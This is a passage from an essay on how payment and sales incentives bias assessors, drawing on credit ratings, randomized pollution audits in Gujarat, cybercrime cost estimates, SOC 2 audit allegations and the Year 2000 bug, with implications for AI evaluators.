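Dimitrov and colleagues explain the change with a theory by the economist Stephen Morris, in which an honest adviser avoids advice that a biased adviser would give. After the crisis many people suspected agencies of flattering their clients, so even a well-deserved high rating could damage an agency's reputation. Liability adds a simpler motive. The evaluator in the earlier example had more to lose from a miss than from a false alarm, so it did best to warn of any danger with a probability above about 5%. If a new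 law tripled its loss from a miss, that threshold would fall to 1.6%, and the evaluator would warn more often on the same evidence.

This kind of overstatement harms the companies being assessed. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, found that after the Dodd-Frank Act, companies with low ratings, for which another downgrade would be very expensive, cut their borrowing and investment relative to similar unrated companies.

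Liability may not explain all of this. Partnoy (2017), in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, argues that regulators thwarted the law's rating reforms, so agencies may have had less to fear than Congress intended. The economy was also recovering after 2010, and when fewer companies default, more warnings turn out to be false. Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, in *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, measured how market prices reacted to rating changes and found instead that ratings became more informative after the law, except for the most complex assets. That exception matters for AI because a frontier model is surely harder to assess than a complicated bond.

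The threat of punishment doesn't seem to have ended favouritism towards clients. S&P and Moody's both settled with the US government over their ratings of mortgage securities and renewed their commitment to quality. But Herpfer and Maturana found that agencies were about as reluctant to make expensive downgrades in 2016 as in 2001. Liability may therefore have made agencies harsher in general but left them lenient towards the clients with the most to lose. These two errors could cancel out in the average rating, but investors would still see inaccurate ratings for individual companies.

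### The Gujarat experiment

None of the rating studies could assign payers at random, and nobody can observe a bond's true risk, only whether the company defaulted. Researchers studying pollution audits can avoid both problems by assigning auditors at random and measuring the pollution themselves.

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who visited in three seasons of the year, took samples of wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the state's pollution regulator. The safeguards seemed strong. Auditors had to meet technical standards and renew their certificates every two years, they couldn't audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certificates for an inaccurate report.

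Plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average. Taking and analysing the samples properly would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind, so many auditors must have skipped some of the measurements.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test another system. Their experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned 240 plants to stay under the old rules and 233 to follow new ones.

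Under the new rules, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom it had to accept. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and a modest profit. Engineering colleges then did backchecks, independent repeats of an assessor's measurement, on a random 20% of the readings. They visited without notice, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.

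In the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. For each pollutant, Duflo and colleagues calculated

(auditor's reading − backcheck reading) / standard deviation of backcheck readings

and averaged the results into a score for each auditor. A score of zero meant that auditor and backcheck agreed, and a negative score meant that the auditor had understated the pollution. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed the same.

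Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors, to find out how honest the audits were. For dust and soot in chimney gases, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the backchecks were over it. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would satisfy the regulator without looking suspiciously good. Auditors also reported some plants as much dirtier than they were, probably because it was cheaper to write down a figure just under the limit than to measure a very low one.

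| | Old rules | New rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Routine backchecks | None | 20% of readings |
| Readings that falsely showed compliance, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
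| Backcheck dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80% and the understatement of pollution levels by nearly 70%. Auditors still reported a suspicious number of readings just below the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Under the new rules, these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading complied. Since this compares the same firms under each set of rules, the difference must come from the rules and not from a switch from dishonest firms to honest ones.

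### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution again in both groups. Plants under the new rules emitted 0.21 standard deviations less on average, and most of the reduction was in water pollution. Presumably these plants cut emissions because they expected the regulator to learn the truth and act on it.

The improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is because plants slightly over the limit had little reason to fear an honest audit. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time when it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when pollution was less than one and a half times the limit.

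The average reduction in pollution also depends heavily on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They think the high readings were genuine, because the same plants had polluted heavily before. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant, including plants' spending on cleaner equipment, and brought benefits worth $7,300. According to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study, the regulator changed its rules statewide in January 2015 to require random assignment and checks on auditors' accuracy.

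Honest audits reduced pollution where the regulator was willing to punish the violations they revealed. The White House accord has no announced means of enforcement, so even an accurate report on an AI developer's model might change very little.

### Limits of the experiment

Every plant under the new rules got random assignment, central payment and backchecks together, and all of them got accuracy pay in the second year. The experiment therefore can't show how much each part contributed, or whether changing the payer would be enough on its own. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently been backchecked under the old rules became more accurate afterwards, which is tentative evidence that backchecks help too.

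Duflo and colleagues doubt that the parts would work well separately. If a central fund pays but plants still choose their auditors, they can keep choosing lenient ones. If auditors get a higher fee but nobody checks their work, they can still invent the readings or take a bribe from the plant. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the backcheckers might collude with the auditors.

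The bias in Gujarat's pollution audits is a poor guide to how much to expect in AI assurance. Plants there paid auditors less than an honest audit cost, and dozens of little-known firms competed for the work. Credit rating agencies are famous and have reputations to protect, and S&P's ratings rose by only a fifth of a category when it began charging issuers. Specialist AI evaluators are probably closer to the rating agencies, because they publish some of their methods and care about their standing among researchers. A cheap certifier with hundreds of small clients could be much more like an auditor in Gujarat.

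The colleges in Gujarat could also check an auditor's reading by measuring the pollution again, whereas AI evaluations often can't be repeated in this way. A plant's wastewater is much the same ten days later, and the colleges used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors. Some AI tests are repeatable too. If an evaluator reports that 8% of a fixed set of attacks succeeded against a model, another evaluator can repeat the attacks, as long as the developer keeps that version of the model available and the first evaluator records the settings. Proposals to copy the Gujarat system for AI would work best for these repeatable tests.

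Backchecks are much less useful for rare failures. Suppose a safeguard fails once in every 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures, and so does the person who repeats the test. The two would probably agree that the safeguard had held, and a bonus for accuracy would reward the evaluator for a result that is weak evidence about the danger. An estimate of how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe involves no measurement to repeat, so a second evaluator can only review the first one's reasoning, and may make the same mistaken assumptions.

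## Whether selling the remedy inflates the danger: cybersecurity

Cybersecurity firms sell protection against attacks, and some also sell certificates of good security. Customers spend more on protection when the danger looks large, but a company that pays for a certificate wants to be told its defences are good enough. If sellers' income skews their judgement, their published estimates of threats should be too high and their certificates too easy to get.

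### How one answer becomes $10 billion

Most estimates of the cost of cybercrime have come from surveys. A firm asks a sample of people how much they lost, takes the average and multiplies it by the population. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) showed how a few answers can dominate the result.

In a survey of 1,000 people in a country of 200 million, each respondent stands for 200,000 people, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national total. If 20 other respondents lost $200 each, together they add $0.8 billion. The estimated national loss would then be $10.8 billion, with 93% of it coming from one answer that nobody had checked.

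That person may have misremembered, counted a dispute with an online shop as fraud, or invented the loss. Such mistakes don't cancel out, because a reported loss can't fall below zero but has no upper limit. Forgetting a $200 loss lowers the total by $40 million, while reporting it as $20,000 raises the total by almost $4 billion.

This has happened in real surveys. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, surveyed about 4,900 people on identity theft and estimated the losses at $15.6 billion. It excluded two answers that would have added $37.3 billion. One of the two people had tried to report a $999,999 theft of intellectual property.

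The rarity of cybercrime makes the problem worse. Florêncio and Herley worked out that one survey of 4,000 people contained about three victims of phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away passwords or card details. If 1% of people are victims and another 1% habitually invent things, up to half of the reported losses could be made up.

The FTC sells no protection, so these errors can arise without a commercial motive. But a seller has less reason than the FTC to look for mistakes that raise the total, and it can choose which surveys to publicise. If one person in 10,000 loses $1 million to fraud and nobody else loses anything, true losses in the country of 200 million are $20 billion. About 90% of surveys of 1,000 people would include no victim and estimate losses at zero, and most of the rest would include one victim and estimate losses at $200 billion. The surveys are right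 on average, but if firms publish only those that find a loss, the published figures will average about $210 billion. Shopping for a mild verdict is a similar kind of selection, but it lowers the estimate of risk.

### Sellers' totals and an independent estimate

*Measuring Cybercrime* (Clayton, 2012), a set of lecture slides, lists some of the best-known estimates of the cost of cybercrime. McAfee, which sells antivirus software, put the worldwide cost at $1 trillion in 2009, a figure that Clayton attributes to "very dubious multiplication". Its competitor Symantec put the cost at $110 billion in 2012, including $20 billion in the United States. Detica, a security company owned by the arms manufacturer BAE, estimated in 2011 that cybercrime cost Britain £27 billion a year. The largest part was theft of intellectual property, which Detica estimated as a percentage of companies' turnover.

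The British government published Detica's figure, and according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Debunking cybercrime myths*, it met with derision. The Ministry of Defence's chief scientific adviser then asked a group of academics and other experts for numbers that were easier to defend. The resulting 2012 study, *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* by Anderson, Barton and colleagues, separated old crimes that have moved online, such as tax fraud, from crimes that computers have changed and from entirely new ones. It also separated victims' direct losses from what everyone spends on defence.

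Dividing the sellers' totals by population makes them easier to compare with the study's figures for direct losses:

| Estimate | Yearly cost per person |
| --- | --- |
| McAfee, worldwide | About $145 |
| Symantec, United States | About $65 |
| Detica, Britain | About £430 |
| Anderson and colleagues: tax and welfare fraud | Low hundreds of pounds or dollars |
| Anderson and colleagues: older frauds that computers have changed, such as card fraud | A few pounds or dollars |
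| Anderson and colleagues: new computer crimes | Tens of pence or cents |

Detica's figure is fairly close to the independent estimate, but the two include different things. Most of the independent estimate is tax and welfare fraud, which predates computers and which antivirus software does not prevent. For the crimes that security products are meant to stop, Anderson and colleagues found direct losses of a few pounds per person.

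They also found that defence often costs more than the crime. The criminals behind a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned about $2.7 million from it, while the world probably spent over $1 billion blocking spam. A summary by the University of Cambridge recommends spending less on antivirus software and more on policing, because a few gangs cause many of the incidents. Anderson and colleagues repeated the study in 2019 and reached broadly the same conclusions, which Schneier (2019) quotes in *The Cost of Cybercrime*.

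These independent figures are rough too. Anderson and colleagues were confident mainly about the orders of magnitude. Florêncio and Herley also had a possible conflict of interest, since they worked for Microsoft, which might have wanted the problem to look smaller because criminals often targeted its software. But readers can check their argument with simple arithmetic.

### The paper on AI and ransomware

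Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In April 2025, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) said that AI was driving 80% of ransomware attacks. The working paper came from the MIT Sloan School of Management, but two of its four authors worked for Safe Security, a company that sells software for managing cyber risk, and one of the two had co-founded the company.

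Siegel and colleagues labelled eight criminal groups as users of AI and then counted every attack by those groups as AI-driven. The eight groups carried out 2,272 of the 2,811 attacks, or 80.83%. Even if all eight labels were correct, this method would count attacks as AI-driven when nobody had used AI in them. If the groups had used AI in a tenth of their attacks, the AI-driven share would have been about 8%.

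Some of the labels were based on weak evidence. The evidence for a group called Akira, which accounted for 314 attacks, was a web page reporting that experts expected it to begin AI-driven attacks in 2025, but the attacks in the count took place in 2024. The paper also gives WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

The total is also wrong. Siegel and colleagues describe the 2,811 attacks as all the ransomware events recorded in 2023 and 2024. But a later table in the paper lists attacks by ten groups, the original eight plus Play and Medusa, and their attacks in 2024 alone add up to exactly 2,811. The calculation therefore seems to have left out every other ransomware group. If so, the 80% is the eight groups' share of attacks by ten groups that the researchers had selected as "AI associated".

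Siegel and colleagues recommended that companies adopt AI-powered defences. One of these was automated measurement of cyber risk, for which they cited an article on Safe Security's own website about how the company was transforming the field.

The figure spread quickly. MIT CAMS's *AI Cybersecurity Conference Meeting Summary* records a speaker repeating it at the university's own conference. In September, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) told readers of a trade publication that the figure came from "comprehensive, real-world data".

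Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitored many of these groups, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". He said that it described almost every major ransomware group as using AI without any evidence, and that the claim was untrue. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reports that MIT Sloan replaced the paper with a note saying it was being updated. Siegel replied that the main points were that criminals' use of AI was increasing, that somebody should find a way to measure it, and that companies could prepare. MIT Sloan also removed references to the paper from an article on its website, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, and added an editor's note explaining the change.

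The mistakes favoured Safe Security's business, but that doesn't prove the business caused them. Two MIT researchers also co-authored the paper, and academics like striking results too. Others who work in security were able to correct the figure because they could see the same attacks, but it had circulated for at least five months by then.

### Clean certificates before large thefts

The payment card industry requires companies that handle card data to meet a security standard called PCI DSS. Large companies generally hire an approved assessor to check them every year. Heartland, an American payment processor, passed its assessment in April 2008. In January 2009 it revealed that criminals had broken into its network, and prosecutors later said they had stolen about 130 million card numbers. The retailer Target was certified in September 2013, about two months before thieves began stealing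 the details of 40 million cards from its shops.

Heartland's chief executive complained that the assessments had been worthless. Visa said that no company had ever been found compliant at the time of its breach. Visa may have been right, since a company can pass an assessment in April and neglect its defences by June. But if every breach is taken as proof that the company had stopped meeting the standard, no breach can ever count against the standard itself.

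Two famous failures are weak evidence of how lenient assessors usually are. If 1,000 certified companies each have a 1% chance of a serious breach in a year, about ten will have one even if every assessor did excellent work, and only those ten will be in the news. Proving that assessors are lenient would require backchecks on a random sample of the assessments, as in Gujarat.

### SOC 2 reports and the Delve allegations

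A start-up that wants to sell software to a large company usually needs a SOC 2 report, which is an accountant's opinion on its security controls. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date, and a Type II report covers whether they worked over a period of months. The start-up chooses and pays the accountant, then shows the report to its customers. Professional rules require the accountant to be independent, and to design the tests and reach the conclusions. The AIUC-1 certificate for AI agents is meant to accompany a SOC 2 report, so the reliability of these reports also matters for AI assurance.

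Delve, an American company founded in 2023, promised to get clients through such audits in days using AI. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, it claimed over 1,000 customers in January 2026. Two months later an employee of one of those customers, under the pseudonym DeepDelver, published a long investigation titled *Delve* (2026). It alleges that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and supplied clients with ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. It also alleges that over 99% of the company's recent clients went to two audit firms that signed whatever they received. DeepDelver also describes a public web page that listed the client's security measures before the client had done any work.

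According to Cyber Matters' *The Delve Reckoning*, 493 of the 494 leaked reports used in the investigation were essentially the same document, down to the grammatical errors, and all 259 Type II reports claimed there had been no security incidents. How surprising the second result is depends on how common reportable incidents are among small start-ups, though Cyber Matters considers it close to miraculous. If each company had a 5% chance of an incident, the chance of none among 259 would be about one in 590,000, but at 1% it would be about 7%. The copied text is stronger evidence, although honest auditors also reuse templates. The most damaging allegation is that the test results were already filled in.

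Delve denied the accusations, and DeepDelver remains anonymous. Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, found the allegations specific enough to take seriously but had not verified them. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve has since left Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed it. Captain Compliance also sells compliance products, so it had a reason to emphasise a competitor's troubles.

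DeepDelver reports that Delve first asked for $15,000 and came down to $6,000 when the client mentioned a competitor. For that price it also offered a second certificate and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone toward the test, the client would have paid only $30 an hour for it. If these figures are accurate, it is hard to see how anybody could have done the work properly for the money, as with the cheap pollution audits in Gujarat.

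The client may not have minded a worthless report, since it needed a document to show its own customers. But IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certificates are flawed, the companies that relied on them may face the legal liability.

RISCPoint, a security and compliance firm, warns in its press release *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) that the whole market is repeating the mistakes that destroyed Arthur Andersen. That could be true, but RISCPoint gains when buyers distrust cheap reports, and one scandal doesn't show how many other SOC 2 reports are unreliable.

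### Whether the bias follows the product

The best-known errors are the ones you would expect from the sellers' incentives. Loss totals and the ransomware figure were too high, and according to Delve's critics, the certificates were too generous. Neither general alarmism nor general complacency among security experts would explain both kinds of error.

Delve charged clients both for help fixing their security and for getting them through the audit. It allegedly understated their security problems, much as the Californian garages passed dirty cars, even though finding more problems would have given it more repairs to sell. The customer's wishes therefore seem to matter more than whether the assessor also sells repairs.

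Some of the evidence on threats fits less well with the idea that selling the remedy inflates the danger. Florêncio and Herley compared a 2007 phishing survey by Gartner, a research company, with three estimates that did not rely on surveys. Gartner's estimate of the share of people who fell victim was ten times higher. One of the three lower estimates came from Trusteer, which sold banks protection against phishing. Trusteer measured attacks directly and agreed with the academic critics, even though it sold a remedy and Gartner mainly sold research. The difference in how the companies measured phishing therefore explains the gap better than the difference in what they sold.

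The examples are also a biased sample. Journalists and researchers notice certificates that come before disasters and threats that were exaggerated. They seldom notice threat reports that were too mild or assessors who failed companies that deserved to pass. A better test would take firms that sell both products and compare their threat reports and certificates with independent measurements.

Until somebody does that, the evidence moderately supports the idea that the direction of a firm's bias depends on what it is selling, but gives much weaker support to any estimate of the bias's size. If the same holds for AI, an evaluator may well overstate the dangers of AI agents in a public report while being too lenient in its private assessment of a paying developer. A reader who knew only that the firm works in AI safety couldn't tell which way to adjust.

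### Attacks that only the sellers see

Security companies reply that they know more than their critics. Their software runs on millions of computers and their staff help victims after a break-in, so they see attacks that police and university researchers never hear about. Many victims also keep quiet for fear of losing customers. Independent estimates based on public records could therefore be too low.

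Both points are fair. Florêncio and Herley's own formula shows that a survey will find only about half of the true number of victims if victims are half as likely as other people to answer, but five times too many if they are five times as likely. Silence among victims is therefore a reason to be unsure about a total in either direction. Even if victims report only half of their losses, the true total is twice the reported one, which is far too small a correction to turn a few pounds per person into hundreds.

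Sellers' private data is most useful for counting attacks and less useful for estimating their cost. A company that blocks a million malicious emails has good evidence that criminals sent them, but it doesn't know how many would have fooled anyone or how much money the victims would have lost. The ransomware paper had a similar weakness, because its long list of attacks didn't show whether the attackers had used AI.

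A seller with better information can also make its estimates easier to check by publishing its definitions, the median loss as well as the average, and the share of the total that comes from the few largest answers. Florêncio and Herley advise readers to disregard surveys that leave these out. Outsiders could then tell whether one or two people account for most of a billion-dollar estimate, and judge it accordingly, without seeing the raw data.

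The sellers have a stronger answer to the finding that defence costs more than crime, which is that losses may be low partly because people bought the defences. If the world stopped spending $1 billion on blocking spam, the spammers would surely earn more than $2.7 million. They earned that amount while the filters were running, so comparing the two figures can't show how much of the spending was unnecessary.

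## Whether a false alarm can be told from a danger averted: the Year 2000 bug

When losses are low after heavy spending on protection, it is hard to tell whether the spending worked or the danger was small. The best-known example is the Year 2000 bug. In the 1990s experts warned that computers around the world would fail when the date changed from 1999 to 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Many of the engineers who did the work think they prevented serious harm, while sceptics think consultants and officials oversold the danger.

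### The fault, the repairs and the bill

Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year, which saved space when storage was expensive. This works while every date falls in the same century. But a program calculating the age in 2000 of somebody born in 1960 would subtract 60 from 00 and get −60 instead of 40. If it sorted records by year, it would put 2000 before 1999. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) mentions a 104-year-old American who was invited in 1992 to join a class of four-year-olds because her birth year, 1888, was stored as 88. The same fault could affect embedded systems, the small computers inside lifts, alarms and factory equipment, which were harder to find and inspect.

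Programmers had three main ways to deal with the bug. They could expand every year to four digits, which was permanent but expensive because all the connected systems had to change too. They could keep two digits and add a rule, such as that 00 to 19 meant 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 meant 1920 to 1999. This was cheaper but only postponed the problem. Or they could replace the system, which, according to Thomas, suppliers and consultants often recommended because it earned them more.

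Nobody kept a reliable account of the total cost. Most of the estimates below come from *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, which had urged companies and agencies to prepare. The last estimate is an early forecast that InformIT attributes to "the Gartner Group and others".

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
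| --- | --- | --- |
| US Office of Management and Budget | US federal government | $8.34 billion |
| US Commerce Department | US government and business | About $100 billion |
| IDC, a market research company | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner, a research and advisory company | United States | $150–225 billion |
| IDC | Worldwide | $320 billion |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | Worldwide | $500 billion |
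| Gartner and others, in advance | Worldwide | About $670 billion |

The highest American estimate came from Gartner, which also sold advice on the bug. But the journalist, who had no repairs to sell, arrived at a higher worldwide figure than IDC. The totals also overstate what the bug cost, because they include spending on new equipment that companies would have bought a few years later anyway.

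### Two explanations for a quiet New Year

Thomas, who led the accounting firm Deloitte's international consulting on the bug, believes the work succeeded. He argues that engineers found and corrected thousands of errors that would otherwise have caused failures. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American government's effort, gave the same explanation in an interview with the Office of International Information Programs (2000). The Senate committee also judged that the spending was necessary. All three had helped carry out or promote the repairs, so they had reason to judge the work favorably.

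The economist John Quiggin, in *The Y2K scare* (2005), thinks most of the money spent on the bug was wasted. He accepts that the repairs prevented some relatively minor problems, and that work was needed in advance on a few systems that must never stop. For nearly everything else he recommends "fix on failure", which means repairing a system only after it goes wrong. Quiggin isn't neutral either, since he had publicly predicted in 1999 that the bug might never cause trouble.

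Neither side has persuaded the other. In *Y2K*, a post written 25 years after the event, Quiggin complains that researchers did almost no serious evaluation of the problem or of the alternatives to mass repair.

### Why quiet alone proves little

In *The last word on Y2K*, Arthur (2000) tells a parable about a town that pays a lot for rat preventers, sees no rats, and then complains about the cost. The townspeople can't tell whether the preventers did their job or no rats were ever coming. They could learn more from a neighbouring town that hired nobody.

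Some invented numbers show how much more. Suppose an observer begins by thinking it equally likely that the danger was real and that forecasters exaggerated it. In a well-prepared country, a quiet New Year is 90% likely if the danger was real, because the repairs probably worked, and 95% likely if it was exaggerated. In an unprepared country, quiet is only 30% likely if the danger was real, but 90% likely if it was exaggerated. With even starting odds, the chance of exaggeration after a quiet New Year is

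chance of quiet if exaggerated / (chance of quiet if exaggerated + chance of quiet if real)

| | Quiet if the danger was real | Quiet if exaggerated | Chance of exaggeration, given quiet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well-prepared country | 90% | 95% | 51% |
| Unprepared country | 30% | 90% | 75% |

If the well-prepared country has no serious failures, the observer's estimated chance that the danger was exaggerated rises only from 50% to 51%. If the unprepared country has none, it rises to 75%. Serious failures in the unprepared country would have raised the estimated chance that the danger was real to 87.5%.

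Two unprepared countries with few failures would raise the chance of exaggeration to 90% if their results were independent. But countries bought much of the same equipment from the same suppliers, so if one supplier had fixed its products without announcing it, that would have prevented failures in several countries. A long list of unprepared countries with few failures is therefore weaker evidence of exaggeration than it looks.

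### Places that did little

Italy is the sceptics' favourite example. According to Umpleby's *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (2001), it appointed a national coordinator only in late 1998, and for several months he had no office, staff or budget. The first government-wide meeting took place in August or September 1999. The Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds* reported that the Senate committee was still worried in September about breakdowns in Italy, China and Russia. Italy had no serious disruption, although court computers failed in Naples and Venice, another court's system erased its 1999 data, and about 20 small towns had miscellaneous problems.

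Small businesses and schools also did little. Reid (1999), in *Countdown to Year 2000 What You See Is What You Get*, cites a survey in which over 40% of 14 million small businesses planned no action. Quiggin reports that unprepared firms and schools had few problems, if any, when they reopened in January. The American government argued that small firms tend not to report faults they can fix quickly. Quiggin replies that the government was in effect admitting that fix on failure worked for them.

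Underreporting was common. The Senate committee noted that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, had officially reported no incidents even though reliable news services had found some. Its chairman, Robert Bennett, said that many people overseas were too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to the Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. People could have hidden thousands of wrong invoices out of embarrassment, but hardly a national power cut or the collapse of a large bank. The scarcity of reported failures is therefore good evidence against the worst predictions but weaker evidence about ordinary faults.

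### Whether late starters borrowed their safety

Engineers reply that the places that seemed unprepared were better prepared than people thought. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the World Bank funded to coordinate national efforts, reports that repairing business software cost about $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996. The price later fell to a few cents because programmers had built tools that found and fixed the dates automatically. Repairing a program of 300,000 lines could then cost $9,000 instead of $300,000 or more.

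Late starters also knew where to look. The first engineers had to search whole power stations and telephone networks for chips that used dates, and then published what they found. Umpleby adds that multinational companies had been helping local utilities in the countries where they operated. When Italy's coordinator began asking key utilities about their repairs, they told him the problem had already been fixed.

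This makes Italy a poor example of a country that did nothing. Thomas quotes estimates that in 1999 Italy spent $97 per telephone line on the bug, compared with $195 in the United States. The number of telephone lines is a rough measure of how computerised a country is. If repairs had become much cheaper by then, half the money could have paid for just as much work.

The reply also weakens the inference. Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that an apparently unprepared country had made its essential repairs. A quiet New Year would then be 70% likely if the danger was real (two-thirds of 90% plus one-third of 30%) and about 93% likely if it was exaggerated. The chance that the danger was exaggerated, given a quiet New Year, falls from 75% to 57%.

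Quiggin has two answers. If safety really depended on checking vast numbers of individual devices, as the public was told, then late starters couldn't have caught up by copying other people's results. And if copying did work, Australia could have saved money by waiting too. His first answer is a good criticism of the advice to check everything, including the office microwave. The second overlooks that one country could save money by waiting only if others had already paid for the tools and the early searches.

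Small firms that did nothing are better evidence for the sceptics, although even they may have benefited from suppliers' repairs. To tell a false alarm from a danger averted, somebody had to examine the equipment and ask what would have happened without any work.

### Faults found before and after the date

Ross Anderson, who later led the 2012 study of cybercrime costs, helped to do this at the University of Cambridge. Its hundred or so departments and colleges resembled a mix of small and medium-sized businesses, with kitchens, laboratories, medical equipment and even aircraft. Anderson (1999), in *The Millennium Bug*, found that most systems were fine and that most of the faulty ones only needed their dates changed by hand. Some equipment, including expensive scanners, would have failed without software patches, which the manufacturers supplied. The university replaced the systems that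 nobody could patch, such as a few electronic door controls, though it could have fitted ordinary locks instead. None of the bugs would have seriously disrupted the university even if everybody had ignored them until January 2000.

Anderson finished the essay on 11 December 1999, so he couldn't have fitted his conclusion to the outcome. He also acknowledged that a large bank might fail to repair its central systems in time, and Cambridge's experience is a poor guide to such organisations.

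Large organisations did find serious faults. The UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000) reports that the Ministry of Defence had about 1,700 critical systems at risk, of which 35% needed fixing and 18% needed major work. The British tax authority spent £30 million on repairs and estimated that a failure could have cost up to £300 million. At that upper figure, the repairs were worth buying if the chance of such a failure was more than 10%, so they could have been sensible even if the systems would probably have survived without them.

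Tests of embedded systems were more reassuring. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. Thomas quotes a report that about 83 of them used dates and that 4% of those, or three or four controllers, had a problem. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2 to 3% of embedded chips to fail, but by the last quarter of 1999 test results implied a rate of 0.001%. Thomas cites an estimate of 7 billion embedded systems worldwide, so the early forecast implied at least 140 million failures and the later rate about 70,000.

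Even a chip that fails a test may do little harm. According to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, a "failure" in power and telephone equipment often meant that managers got incorrect information while the service continued. Umpleby reports that 80% of the failures after New Year were insignificant, 16% interrupted a service briefly and 4% caused a significant interruption.

One of the worst known failures gave no obvious sign. From January 2000, a computer system in nine British hospitals miscalculated pregnant women's dates of birth and so misjudged their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. More than 150 women received wrong results, and some at high risk were told they needed no further tests. Staff discovered the fault after a health visitor noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition. Fix on failure, which works for a cash register that stops, is dangerous for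 a system that keeps giving plausible wrong answers.

The evidence suggests that the danger was real in many large administrative and financial systems, and that forecasters greatly exaggerated it for embedded chips, small businesses and society as a whole. It doesn't show how much of the spending was necessary.

### Who exaggerated, and why

Gartner had a remedy seller's incentive to exaggerate, and its forecasts look far too high. Computerworld's *Japan, China face Y2K crunch* reports that it expected a third of companies in South Korea to have at least one "mission-critical" failure. Tech Monitor reports forecasts of half the companies in Japan and Germany, and two-thirds of those in Russia and China. The Senate committee's final report gives no comparable counts for those countries, but it cites surveys in which about 5% of private firms in Britain had computer failures of any kind. Its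 highest such figure is for France, where more than 15% of small businesses had malfunctions. Repairs made after Gartner's forecasts may have spared some companies, but they can hardly explain the whole gap.

Other sellers exploited the fear more directly. Thomas, who had sold such services himself, says some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, forcing customers to buy replacements. Anderson had seen similar behaviour before, when computer manufacturers sponsored papers claiming that the average firm couldn't survive long without its computers, and then sold backup machines. When a bomb in the City of London destroyed the systems of hundreds of firms in the early 1990s, none was reported to have gone out of business.

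But plenty of people with nothing to sell were also too pessimistic. In July 1998 Anderson put the chance of serious national disruption in Britain at 5%, of lesser but significant disruption at 15%, and of indirect harm through business failures overseas at 60%. That left a 20% chance of no measurable damage to the economy, which is roughly what happened. The Senate committee, which had no repairs to sell, was also surprised by how little went wrong abroad.

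Quiggin thinks consultants amplified the panic but didn't cause it. He puts more weight on managers' fear of blame, which was like an evaluator's fear of missing a danger, except that the managers also risked being sued. Umpleby describes a British project manager who expected only small effects but didn't tell his superiors, because he needed their support to get the work done.

Journalists also preferred alarming stories. Anderson's early warnings got "massive coverage", but reporters found his later reassurance boring. By November 1999 the American government had good reason to expect few serious disruptions around the world. According to Umpleby, the press said "good news is no news" to explain its lack of interest.

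Some people with an obvious interest in reassuring the public turned out to be right. Outside forecasters dismissed many national coordinators' statements as self-serving, but the International Y2K Cooperation Center found that the coordinators' predictions were almost always more accurate than the forecasters'. The Center worked closely with the coordinators, so its finding isn't independent. Its explanation is still plausible: the coordinators knew their own systems and would have had to answer for a false reassurance within months.

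### What to record before the next warning

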